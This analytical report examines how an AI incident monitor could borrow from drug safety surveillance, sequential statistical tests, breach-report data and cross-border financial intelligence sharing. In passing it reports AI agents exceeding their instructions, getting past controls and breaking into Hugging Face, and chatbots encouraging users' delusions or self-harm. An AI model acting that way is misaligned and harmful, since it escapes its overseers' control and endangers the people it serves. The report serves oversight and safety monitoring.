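A high ratio is only a reason for experts to investigate. In 2025 the EU system received about 1.77 million reports, and the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals for medicines with EU-wide approval. The EU's safety committee then assessed 60 confirmed signals, including some for medicines approved by individual countries. Of these, 26 led to new information for patients and doctors, and 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year. One signal concerned older people who needed hospital care after receiving a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. EudraVigilance data was central to assessing it.

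The agency also tried having companies search EudraVigilance for signals about selected substances. From February 2018 to December 2025, companies sent 61 separate notifications. Regulators judged 13 of them valid and confirmed one. An AI monitor should probably do its own analysis too, even if companies supply the data.

### Missing reports, publicity and delay

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of reactions that went unreported. The median was 94%. At that rate, the 40 reports of liver damage would represent about 670 cases. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which would put the true number between about 220 and 2,000.

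Under-reporting distorts the ratios because doctors don't report the same proportion of every reaction to every drug. If they did, all four numbers in the table would shrink by the same factor and the ratios would stay the same. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre warns that the same reaction may be under-reported more for one drug than for another. If doctors were twice as likely to report liver damage from a new drug as from an old one, that difference alone could roughly double the new drug's ratio.

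*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijón et al., 2023) reviewed 65 studies and found that health professionals most often failed to report reactions because they mistakenly believed that only severe ones need reporting, or because they put the task off. The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, blames under-reporting in hospitals on lack of time and complicated paperwork. It describes software that searches discharge summaries, which could find reactions without requiring another form.

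Publicity causes the opposite problem by inflating the number of reports. In 2007 the maker of New Zealand's main thyroid tablet changed the pill's inactive ingredients and appearance but kept the active drug the same. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009), in *Thyroxine*, report that the old tablet had drawn 14 reports in 30 years, while the new one drew more than 1,400 in 18 months, amid heavy media coverage. Some patients may have had real trouble switching, but attention explains more of the roughly 2,000-fold rise in the reporting rate than the new ingredients do.

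The system is also slow. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found a median of six years between the first report of a reaction and the first country's decision to withdraw the drug. Case reports were the supporting evidence for 72% of the withdrawals, so reports do eventually get dangerous drugs off the market. The FDA now publishes reports faster, but this removes only a few months of the delay.

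### Rofecoxib

Reports work best for revealing harms that are rare and strange, like the limb defects thalidomide caused. They did badly at revealing the harm from rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999 as Vioxx.

The first strong hint that rofecoxib might cause heart attacks came in 2000, from a trial of about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. A later trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the difference it found. Patients on rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

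At the trial's rates, a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib for a year would have expected 0.75 such events, compared with 0.39 without the drug. She could not have noticed that difference. Few doctors suspect the painkiller when a 68-year-old smoker with arthritis has a heart attack. Cases in which nobody suspects the drug are not reported, and no statistical method can recover them.

Health records could have revealed that the painkiller rofecoxib was causing heart attacks, because they include heart attacks whether or not a doctor blames a medicine. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, used the records of Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital group. They estimated that rofecoxib had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate relies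 on applying risks from trials to the whole country, but even half the lower figure would be 44,000 extra cases from a harm that the reporting system had failed to catch.

### Asking insurers for totals

In 2007, partly because of rofecoxib, Congress told the FDA to build a system that could search health records for such harms. The FDA built Sentinel, which links insurers and health systems covering many millions of people. The FDA sends these organisations a question, called a *distributed query*. They run it on their own records and return only totals, so the FDA does not collect the records in one place.

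1. Each organisation copies its records into a common format, so that a prescription or a diagnosis looks the same everywhere.
2. The FDA chooses a question, such as how many people had a heart attack within a year of starting a certain painkiller, compared with people who started a different one.
3. A coordinating centre turns the question into a program and sends it to every organisation.
4. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and checks the results.
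5. It returns counts, typically broken down by age group and sex, along with the total time that patients spent on each drug. The centre then combines the answers.

These totals include people who took the drug and stayed well, so the FDA can calculate a rate. This mattered for dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in the United States in 2010. The FDA soon received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the old standard. But doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding and had little reason to report it. When the FDA checked using Sentinel's pilot version, it found that bleeding in the gut and brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran.

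That first query adjusted little for differences between the patients on each drug. A later FDA study of about 134,000 older Americans adjusted for many more of these differences. It found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but 28% more major bleeding in the gut. The quick query was enough to show that the large number of reports was misleading, but not to settle how safe the drug was.

Sentinel uses insurers' records, which exist mainly for billing, so it misses medicines people buy without a prescription and symptoms they never mention to a doctor. Somebody usually has to choose a drug and a harm before running a query, and reports remain a good source of ideas for what to choose. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues write in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that Sentinel began with a narrow set of harms and expanded as its infrastructure matured.

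### What an AI monitor could borrow

Gailmard and colleagues want a similar gradual start for AI. Developers would have to report a narrow class of severe events, while users and businesses could report anything else voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended adverse-event reporting, and pointed out that regulators may already have the powers to deal with much of what such reports reveal. Voluntary reports would matter most for diffuse psychological harm, which might never trigger a compulsory report.

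The low standard of proof would transfer well to AI. A psychiatrist should be able to report that a patient's delusions grew during months of conversation with a chatbot, without having to show that the chatbot caused this. Her report could name the app, give the dates and describe what happened. The drug guideline lists the development of dependency among events that can be serious without a hospital stay, which could be a starting point for reports of people who can't stop talking to a chatbot.

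Disproportionality analysis would also be useful because it doesn't require companies to disclose how many users they have. Singapore's proposed pilot, for example, would collect incident reports without exposure figures, but its organisers could still check whether delusions made up an unusually large share of the reports about one chatbot. For a companion app, other companion apps would be a fairer comparison than all AI products, because an app people use for companionship will attract more reports about mental health than one they use for spreadsheets.

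But the method fails if every product has the same fault. If all popular chatbots flatter deluded users to the same degree, each will have a ratio of about 1, however many people they harm. Drug databases cover thousands of substances that work in different ways, so one bad drug stands out. Chatbots are less varied, since a few companies supply most of them worldwide and train them by similar methods.

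Drugs also stay the same for longer than AI models. A tablet usually has the same active ingredient and dose for years, while a developer may change a hosted model every week. Forty reports about one drug are a decent sample, but forty reports spread evenly over ten versions of a chatbot leave four per version, below the five-report minimum that Panajotovikj and Mestres used. Pooling the versions might hide a fault that only one of them has. Reports would need to include the date of each conversation so that the company could work out which version the person had used.

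Drug regulators also benefit from prescriptions, because a doctor or pharmacist usually knows what a patient takes and in what dose. Few doctors ask about chatbots, and a patient may use several. Chatbot use also has no standard dose, and people use the same product to plan holidays and to talk about suicide.

The most serious gap is in records of harm. Sentinel can connect a drug to a hospital stay because the same insurer often pays for both. With chatbots, AI companies hold the conversations and hospitals hold the diagnoses. Distributed queries could still count events in AI companies' logs, but they could not show what happened to users afterwards unless someone linked the two sets of records, probably with users' consent.

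Psychological harm is therefore likely to resemble the harm from rofecoxib more than the harm from thalidomide. Insomnia, anxiety and depression are common, and a family doctor who sees a few more cases has no reason to suspect a chatbot. Reports may pick up bizarre delusions that mention an AI by name, but detecting a small rise in ordinary depression would require health records or repeated surveys.

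Fraud and runaway agents fit the drug model even less well. No professional examines a hacked website the way a doctor examines a patient, and a fraud victim may be too embarrassed to report it. Criminals also change their methods when they learn someone is watching, and they could use AI to flood a public reporting form with thousands of convincing false cases. A 15-day reporting deadline is tolerable for a drug that people take for years, but it would be too slow for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, which did their damage in three days.

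An AI monitor could ask for action on weaker evidence than drug regulators need, at least where an earlier version of the model was safer and is still available. Regulators want strong evidence before withdrawing a medicine because withdrawal can leave patients without treatment. The developer of a hosted model can often switch users back to the previous version within hours, and restore the new one if the alarm proves false. This would not work for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

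## How quickly could AI data separate a real harm from noise?

Reports of harm from a chatbot might double in a month because the chatbot has become more dangerous, because it has twice as many users, because a news story has prompted people to report old cases, or because the organisation that collects the reports has begun to accept near misses. A monitor has to rule out the last three explanations before it asks a company to withdraw a model, and it has to do so quickly, because a real harm would be spreading in the meantime.

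The total can depend heavily on what counts as a case. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model counted two cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two general entries, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

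### Correcting for exposure

The method that Mengesha and colleagues propose begins with a narrow question in a fixed form: among certain people or systems, in a certain situation, how many harmful events happen in a given period? Analysts then estimate two numbers for each of two periods, the amount of harm and the amount of exposure. They use official records if any exist, combine partial sources if not, and ask experts as a last resort. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, the analysts give no estimate. Otherwise they divide harm by exposure and see which way each figure is moving:

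| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Their main example is conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Bad responses therefore rose by about two thirds, but their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%, so the trend counts as "mitigating".

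The estimate is less certain than it looks. It applies OpenAI's October 2025 figure for users in distress, 0.15% of weekly users, to every chatbot in both years, so it would miss any change in that proportion. The share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure figures, they found a 58.6% probability that the harm was "mitigating" and a 9.8% probability that it was escalating. Otherwise, the trend was too unclear to classify.

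A monitor that compared only annual totals would also miss changes within the year. The calculation assumes that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60% of these conversations in July 2025 and 8% in October. Unless the number of conversations grew more than sevenfold in those three months, the number of bad responses had fallen by October, even though the annual total rose.

The method works least well for crime, because attackers don't declare what they are doing and victims rarely report failed attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in deepfake scams or in AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. A monitor without exposure figures could still compare reports with other reports, as drug regulators do, but it could not tell whether each use was becoming more dangerous.

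### Six phases, and the example of self-driving cars

Health agencies often have to act in an epidemic while case counts are late and incomplete, so they describe its stage instead of waiting for exact numbers. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt this idea to AI and define six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody has looked.
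2. Rare occurrence: scattered cases appear, at a very low rate relative to use.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated: cases continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe effects.
6. Rare, mitigated: cases are few and mild because controls work.

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a safeguard stops working. Each phase suggests a different response, from watching for early warnings to compulsory reporting and audits. But identifying any phase after the first requires a rate, and most AI harms have no reliable figure for exposure. For example, developers have disclosed several control incidents, but without a public count of agent hours, nobody can tell whether such incidents are rare or increasing rapidly.

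Self-driving cars are the best-measured case. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report any collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. Crashes are hard to overlook, and miles are roughly comparable across companies.

National figures show why mileage matters. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90%. They estimate that the cars' mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. Even for these national figures, they had to piece together the 2025 mileage from industry estimates and announcements by Waymo, the largest operator.

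Abraham and colleagues used California's records to test how much can be learned from news reports alone. They compared the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with the number of collisions that companies had to report. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. When they assigned phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, slightly more than the 9.7% expected by chance. The average delay in the news-based data was 170 days, while California requires companies to report collisions within ten days.

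They conclude that a panel of experts, not software alone, should assign phases, using the data as one input. Their study of deepfakes suggests that adjusted data might help such a panel. Raw counts surged in 2023, but after adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools, the researchers found a lasting rise that began in March 2022. However, they used data that ran to September 2025, so a panel in 2022 might not have noticed the rise. They also measured availability by the "stars" that programmers gave deepfake projects on GitHub, which are a poor measure of how many people used the tools.

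### How many conversations to sample

Suppose a harm occurs once in a million conversations and trained reviewers can always recognise it. The chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains no case at all is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

If a harm occurs in one in a million conversations, a monitor would need a sample of about 3 million to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. The 250,000 conversations that Anthropic examined before the US midterms would have had a 22% chance of including one.

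The monitor needs a larger sample to detect growth. Three million conversations contain three cases on average, but they would contain six or more about 8% of the time by chance, so six cases would be weak evidence of a doubling. Ten million conversations contain ten cases on average. If the monitor raised an alert at 16 or more, it would raise a false alert about 5% of the time when the rate had not changed, and it would detect a true doubling about 84% of the time.

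These figures assume that cases are independent. If one person returned to the same delusion every night, 30 conversations could reflect a single illness. For psychological harm, a monitor should sample users and look at several weeks of each person's conversations.

### A million false alarms

Nobody can read ten million conversations, so a company would have an automated classifier scan them first. Suppose the classifier has 99% *sensitivity*, meaning that it catches 99% of true cases, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations. It scans a billion conversations, of which 1,000 are true cases:

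| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless conversations | about 1,000,000 | about 999,000,000 |

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. If the company banned every flagged user or reported them to the police, it would almost always be acting against someone who had done nothing wrong.

The total number of flags is also nearly useless for spotting a trend. If true cases doubled, the total would rise by 990, or about 0.1%. A count of a million varies by about that much by chance, and even a small change to the filter would shift it by much more.

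But the classifier still helps, because true cases make up about one in a thousand flagged conversations, compared with one in a million of all conversations. If reviewers check a random sample of 10,000 flagged conversations, they should find about ten true cases, as many as they would find in ten million unfiltered ones. With the same alert level of 16 cases, they would have about the same chance of catching a doubling. A monitor should therefore ask companies for the number of confirmed cases in a fixed sample of flags, as well as the total number of flags.

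A second classifier could reduce the reading further. If it caught 90% of the true cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the false ones, it would leave 891 true cases and about 1,000 false alarms. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. The second would add little if, for example, both flagged a novelist's dialogue about suicide.

### Checking the data every day

A monitor that wants early warning will check new figures every day, and repeated checks are another source of false alerts. If a test gives a false alert on 5% of days with no real harm, the monitor has a 79% chance of at least one false alert in 30 such days and should expect about 18 over a year.

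Vaccine regulators have the same problem. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses health records to look for side effects, needed a method that could cope with weekly checks, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, so it developed the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that analysts set a *critical value* before they begin, based on the false-alert risk they will accept, the number of checks and the amount of data they expect. At each check, they calculate how much better the data fit a raised risk than a normal one. They declare a signal as soon as this score exceeds the critical value.

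For simple counts, with *c* cases found so far and *μ* expected, the score is:

c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

The log-likelihood ratio is zero if the observed number of cases, *c*, is no larger than the expected number, *μ*. Suppose reviewers normally confirm one case a day in which a chatbot encouraged a user's delusion. After the developer updates the model, the monitor watches for ten days and accepts a 5% risk of a false alert over the whole period. The critical value, at which the monitor raises an alert, is then about 3.5.

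| Day | Cases expected so far | Cases found so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 11 | 4.1 |

An ordinary test would have raised an alert on the first day, since four or more cases would appear by chance on only 2% of normal days. MaxSPRT would not raise one until the fourth day, because it is designed to allow daily checks without frequent false alerts.

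The wait depends mostly on how much cases rise and how many there are on a normal day. In this example, a sustained doubling of the daily rate would take about nine days to cross the threshold, and a tripling about three. If reviewers confirmed ten cases on a normal day instead of one, a doubling would take about a day. Combining data from several companies would therefore speed up detection, as long as they all defined a case the same way.

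MaxSPRT has a decent record with drugs. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test on six years of records from about eight million insured Americans. Researchers tested five drugs with known risks, including the painkiller rofecoxib, and two drugs as harmless comparisons. MaxSPRT found the expected problem for four of the five risky drugs and gave no signal for the harmless comparisons. More recently, researchers in South Korea used it for monthly checks on COVID-19 vaccines, according to *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*.

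MaxSPRT accounts for chance but not for changes in how people collect the data. In early work on the Datalink, an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its newer replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. The most likely reason was that the health systems had become better at recording seizures. An AI company that improved its filter could create the same false impression. As a safeguard, a monitor could follow the example of the harmless drugs and also run the test on something the update should not affect. If that also sets off an alert, the measurement has probably changed.

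Sequential tests also assume that old data stay fixed, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. Incident reports often change because companies find more victims, withdraw mistaken reports or discover that two reports describe one event. A monitor should keep a copy of the data as they stood at each check so it can tell new cases from revisions.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan had a surge in personal data leaks in October 2026, the kind of change an AI monitor would want to detect. Japanese companies must report such leaks within three to five days of discovering them, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). The counts below come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks caused by unauthorised access. The October count covers only half the month, so daily averages are used to compare it with the others.

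| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the April to June average and five times the September rate. Chance cannot explain an increase that large. Growth in exposure cannot explain it either, because the number of Japanese companies with websites did not grow ninefold in half a year.

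A more serious possibility is that public attention led companies to find and report more leaks. On 6 October a minister warned the public about leaks, and on 9 October the government told companies to check their web systems, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). By 12 October the ruling party was describing a "state of emergency in cyber space", according to *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some companies probably looked harder and found older break-ins. But publicity should mostly add small leaks that companies might otherwise have missed or ignored, and the number of very large leaks rose even faster. Leaks affecting over a million people went from seven in three months to 22 in 16 days, about 18 times the earlier rate.

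The number of attacks probably rose less than the number of reports. The commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. One attack in November, on a service run by the Japanese firm Plaid, caused leaks at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each had filed a report, that attack would have produced more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October. However, the commission's count leaves out banks and telecoms companies, which report to other authorities.

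Other figures support the view that the change was real. ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026) reports that leaks disclosed by listed companies and their subsidiaries also reached a record between January and October. The private survey that covered the Plaid attack counted 237 breaches in November, but it uses a different method, so the crisis had not necessarily eased since October.

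None of these figures shows that AI was responsible. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office described attackers who searched web systems exhaustively and stole personal data fairly quickly, and judged it highly likely that they had used AI. AI use fits the evidence, but a newly discovered flaw in popular software or a few well-organised gangs might also explain it. Investigators would need the attackers' tools or the model operator's logs to settle the question. A monitor could still have warned other countries about the attacks before anyone knew the cause.

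The increase might even have been detectable before October. At the April to June rate, July and August together would have had about 350 reports, but they had 447. The MaxSPRT score for that difference is about 12, far above the critical value of roughly 4 for a monitoring period of this length. The score somewhat overstates the evidence, because it treats reports as independent when several can come from one attack, and because three months is a short baseline. But the baseline was not unusually low. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the whole of the previous fiscal year, a lower average of 3.4 a day. The increase therefore still deserved an investigation five weeks before the minister's warning. However, the commission first published preliminary figures only after the October surge.

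### Britain's warning

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The warning included no count, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. But it is better evidence about AI than the Japanese figures, because the agency named the tools. The most prominent was Artex, software that lets AI agents carry out an attack. The NCSC said the agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and that their activity was "noisy" and so easy to detect.

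The agency's earlier statements show how slowly a trend can become visible. On 22 September, a comparable rise in attacks had not yet appeared (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, experts had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September. The public warning therefore came eight to twelve weeks after the rise began, even though the agency was looking for it.

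### From event to alert

The table adds up the delays in real examples from the three test cases. The last two columns estimate what a monitor might achieve with better data.

| Test case | Delays so far | Total | Possible delay | Data that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm | Up to 12 months to complete a year of data, then about 4 for analysis | Up to 16 months | About 4 weeks | Weekly rate of bad responses, by model version |
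| Criminal misuse | 8 to 12 weeks from the start of Britain's rise to the warning | 8 to 12 weeks | About 2 weeks after victims discover the attacks | Daily breach reports grouped by attack, and account bans from hosts |
| Agents exceeding instructions | 46 days from internet access to the Hugging Face break-in, 9 to identify the agents, 1 to disclose | 56 days | 2 or 3 days | Automatic checks of agents' logs, with a report whenever an agent gets past a control |

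For psychological harm, most of the delay comes from waiting for data. The comparison of 2024 with 2025 appeared in the spring of 2026, so a harmful update from January 2025 could have gone unassessed for more than a year. With weekly figures, a monitor might need a week to receive the data, two to be confident of a doubling, and one to check that the filter had not changed. The monitor could work this fast only by counting bad responses, which occur immediately. Resulting illness may take months to develop, and hospital records of it would arrive even later.

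For crime, the estimate allows up to five days for companies to report, as in Japan, a few more days for the test, and several to group reports from the same attack. It leaves out the time between a break-in and its discovery. The Japanese series dates each case by when the regulator received the report, so it cannot be used to measure this delay. Adding the date of the break-in to the reporting form would make that possible. Account bans could give an earlier warning if the attackers used a hosted model, but the NCSC says many of them rely on cheap open models or illegal resellers of access.

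With agents, the company already has the data. Harms are detected late because nobody examines the data, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, or because nobody understands what it means, as with OpenAI's early warnings. One agent breaking into another company is reason enough for an alert, so statistics would add little in such cases. A monitor would need trend tests mainly for the small breaches that happen every day.

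Automation would shorten all of these delays, but people would still need to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues describe companies that use fast filters during a conversation, slower classifiers on whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs to find failures the faster checks miss. Yet people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cloud-service incidents that Yan and colleagues (2025) studied, and software can usually recognise technical faults more easily than a user's slow decline. A monitor should therefore give families, doctors and website owners a simple way to report problems, and test their reports alongside the companies' figures every day.

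## How do financial authorities share confidential data across borders?

Financial authorities run two systems for sharing confidential data across borders. In one, banks report suspected crimes to a national *financial intelligence unit*, which may pass the information to units abroad. In the other, supervisors pool figures on how much the world's largest banks owe each other. An AI monitor would need something like both, because a report about a fraud gang's account should go to investigators, while illness caused by a chatbot might be detectable only in totals from many companies.

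### From a bank in Ohio to a bank in Lisbon

Suppose four pensioners each send $9,000 to a new account at a bank in Ohio, and the account holder moves the money to Lisbon the next day. The bank's software flags the transfers, and an employee decides they look like fraud.

1. The bank files a *suspicious-activity report* with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the American financial intelligence unit. The form asks who was involved, which accounts they used, the dates and amounts, and the type of activity. The bank adds a written account of what happened.
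2. FinCEN stores the report in a database that 464 American agencies can search.
3. An investigator who finds it wants to know who owns the account in Lisbon. FinCEN asks Portugal's unit through the Egmont Group, a network of 182 financial intelligence units with its own secure channel.
4. Portugal's unit gets the answer from the bank in Lisbon and sends it back, stating how FinCEN may use it.
5. FinCEN gives the answer to the investigator. Anyone who wants to use it for another purpose needs Portugal's permission.

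A US bank's duty to report suspicious transactions comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must report transactions that add up to at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that someone is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. It must file the report within 30 days of detecting the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. If the crime is still going on, it must also phone the police immediately.

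By law, nobody can sue a bank for filing a report, and neither the bank nor the government may reveal that the report exists, even in response to a subpoena. The underlying facts are not secret, though. In September 2026, American regulators confirmed that a bank may tell a customer it closed an account because of suspected fraud (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026).

Banks that break the rules can face large penalties. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, the second time it had penalised the firm.

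The exchange with Portugal has a weaker legal basis. The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) bind its members, but each unit needs authority under its own country's law to share information. A request must be specific and give a reason, and a unit that asks several countries at once must explain what links them to the case. The unit that receives the request can refuse if the requesting unit would not protect the information or does not cooperate in return, but not just because local law requires banks to keep customers' affairs secret.

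The rules encourage units to send at least an interim reply within 30 business days, or about six weeks. If the bank in Ohio took its full 30 days to report and FinCEN wrote to Lisbon the same day, the investigator could wait 72 days for a first answer, and by then the money would probably be gone.

Financial intelligence units can move faster when a victim asks for help. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program works with foreign units to recover stolen money. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million through the program. Foreign partners froze half of that money, and victims got back $95.5 million.

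### Millions of reports, and how many matter

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year. Very little of this information leaves the country. FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, answered 1,115 requests from its foreign counterparts that year and volunteered information 359 times, although one answer can draw on many reports.

Nobody knows what share of the reports leads to action. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports are useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped. Two years later, GAO found that the government still had no comprehensive data on outcomes.

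Partial figures suggest that the share is small. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2017. At the median bank that kept count, 4% of the reports led to further questions from law enforcement. If that share held for all the banks, law enforcement followed up on roughly one alert in 600. In Europe, police investigated about one in ten of the nearly one million transactions that banks flagged in 2014, according to BusinessLIVE's *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017).

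Counting follow-up questions understates how much the police use the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. Figures from the US tax authority's criminal investigators are better evidence. In 2025, the main subject of 88.6% of their new cases already appeared in a Bank Secrecy Act filing, but only 11.7% of their investigations started from such a filing. The reports therefore seem to help much more with crimes investigators already know about than with discovering new ones.

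The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, concludes that the police should get a warrant for the records instead. It calculates that 28.7 million filings may have helped with 5,957 FBI arrests, a success rate of 0.02%. That comparison is unfair because about three quarters of the filings are routine reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which banks must file whether or not they suspect anything. Other agencies besides the FBI also use the data.

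A warrant also requires someone to have noticed a crime, so it would not help a monitor find a new one. A large collection of reports can help with that. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports on investment scams that overseas criminals run with digital assets, and identified $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. It had also warned banks about deepfake fraud in November 2024, so a financial intelligence unit can already warn about some criminal uses of AI. But FinCEN published the scam analysis eight months after the last report it covered, and more than two and a half years after the first.

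Penalties encourage banks to report too much, because a bank may be fined for missing a money launderer, while a pointless report costs it only the paperwork. Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025), which reviewed official evaluations of 23 jurisdictions, found that recurring problems in the weaker systems included defensive or poor-quality reports, slow replies to foreign requests and a reluctance to volunteer information. American bank regulators proposed in 2026 to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated mistakes. An AI monitor's members could similarly penalise companies for having no working system to detect incidents, rather than for every incident they miss.

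Thresholds can also go out of date. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed since 1972. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and eliminated at least 90% of the reports. Law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of the reports through FinCEN's main portal between 2014 and 2023. California's threshold for AI developers is a fixed amount of computing power, so it will instead exclude increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient.

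### What supervisors could not see in 2008

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, each country's supervisors knew what their own banks stood to lose, but nobody knew the total across countries. In *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*, Hsu (2023), then acting head of the American agency that supervises national banks, recalls that supervisors from several countries were "scrambling" to work out which banks were exposed to Lehman and the insurer AIG. He traces the solution to a simple table.

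In the mid-2000s, many large banks bought top-rated debt that paid, say, 0.25% and insured it against default for 0.15%. The remaining 0.10% looked like free money. But most of the insurance came from the same few specialist firms, and if one of them failed along with the debt, its promises would be worthless. Examiners at two American agencies compared notes and listed how much protection each bank had bought from each insurer. With invented figures, and with banks from three countries, such a table might look like this:

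| Protection bought | Insurer X | Insurer Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank in New York | $6 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Bank in London | $7 billion | $1 billion | $8 billion |
| Bank in Zurich | $5 billion | $4 billion | $9 billion |
| All three banks | $18 billion | $7 billion | $25 billion |

A supervisor in London would know about $7 billion of promises from Insurer X. Only the bottom row shows that X has promised $18 billion and might be unable to pay.

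AI has the same pattern because many apps run on a few models. If 40 app providers each saw three conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a delusion, none would have much reason to worry. A table listing cases by provider and model might show that all 120 came from the same version of one model.

During the crisis, supervisors from several countries used the same template to combine their banks' exposures. This proved useful in 2011, when fears of a Greek default grew into fears about other governments and their banks. Hsu says it was the only way for the authorities to see the exposures as a whole.

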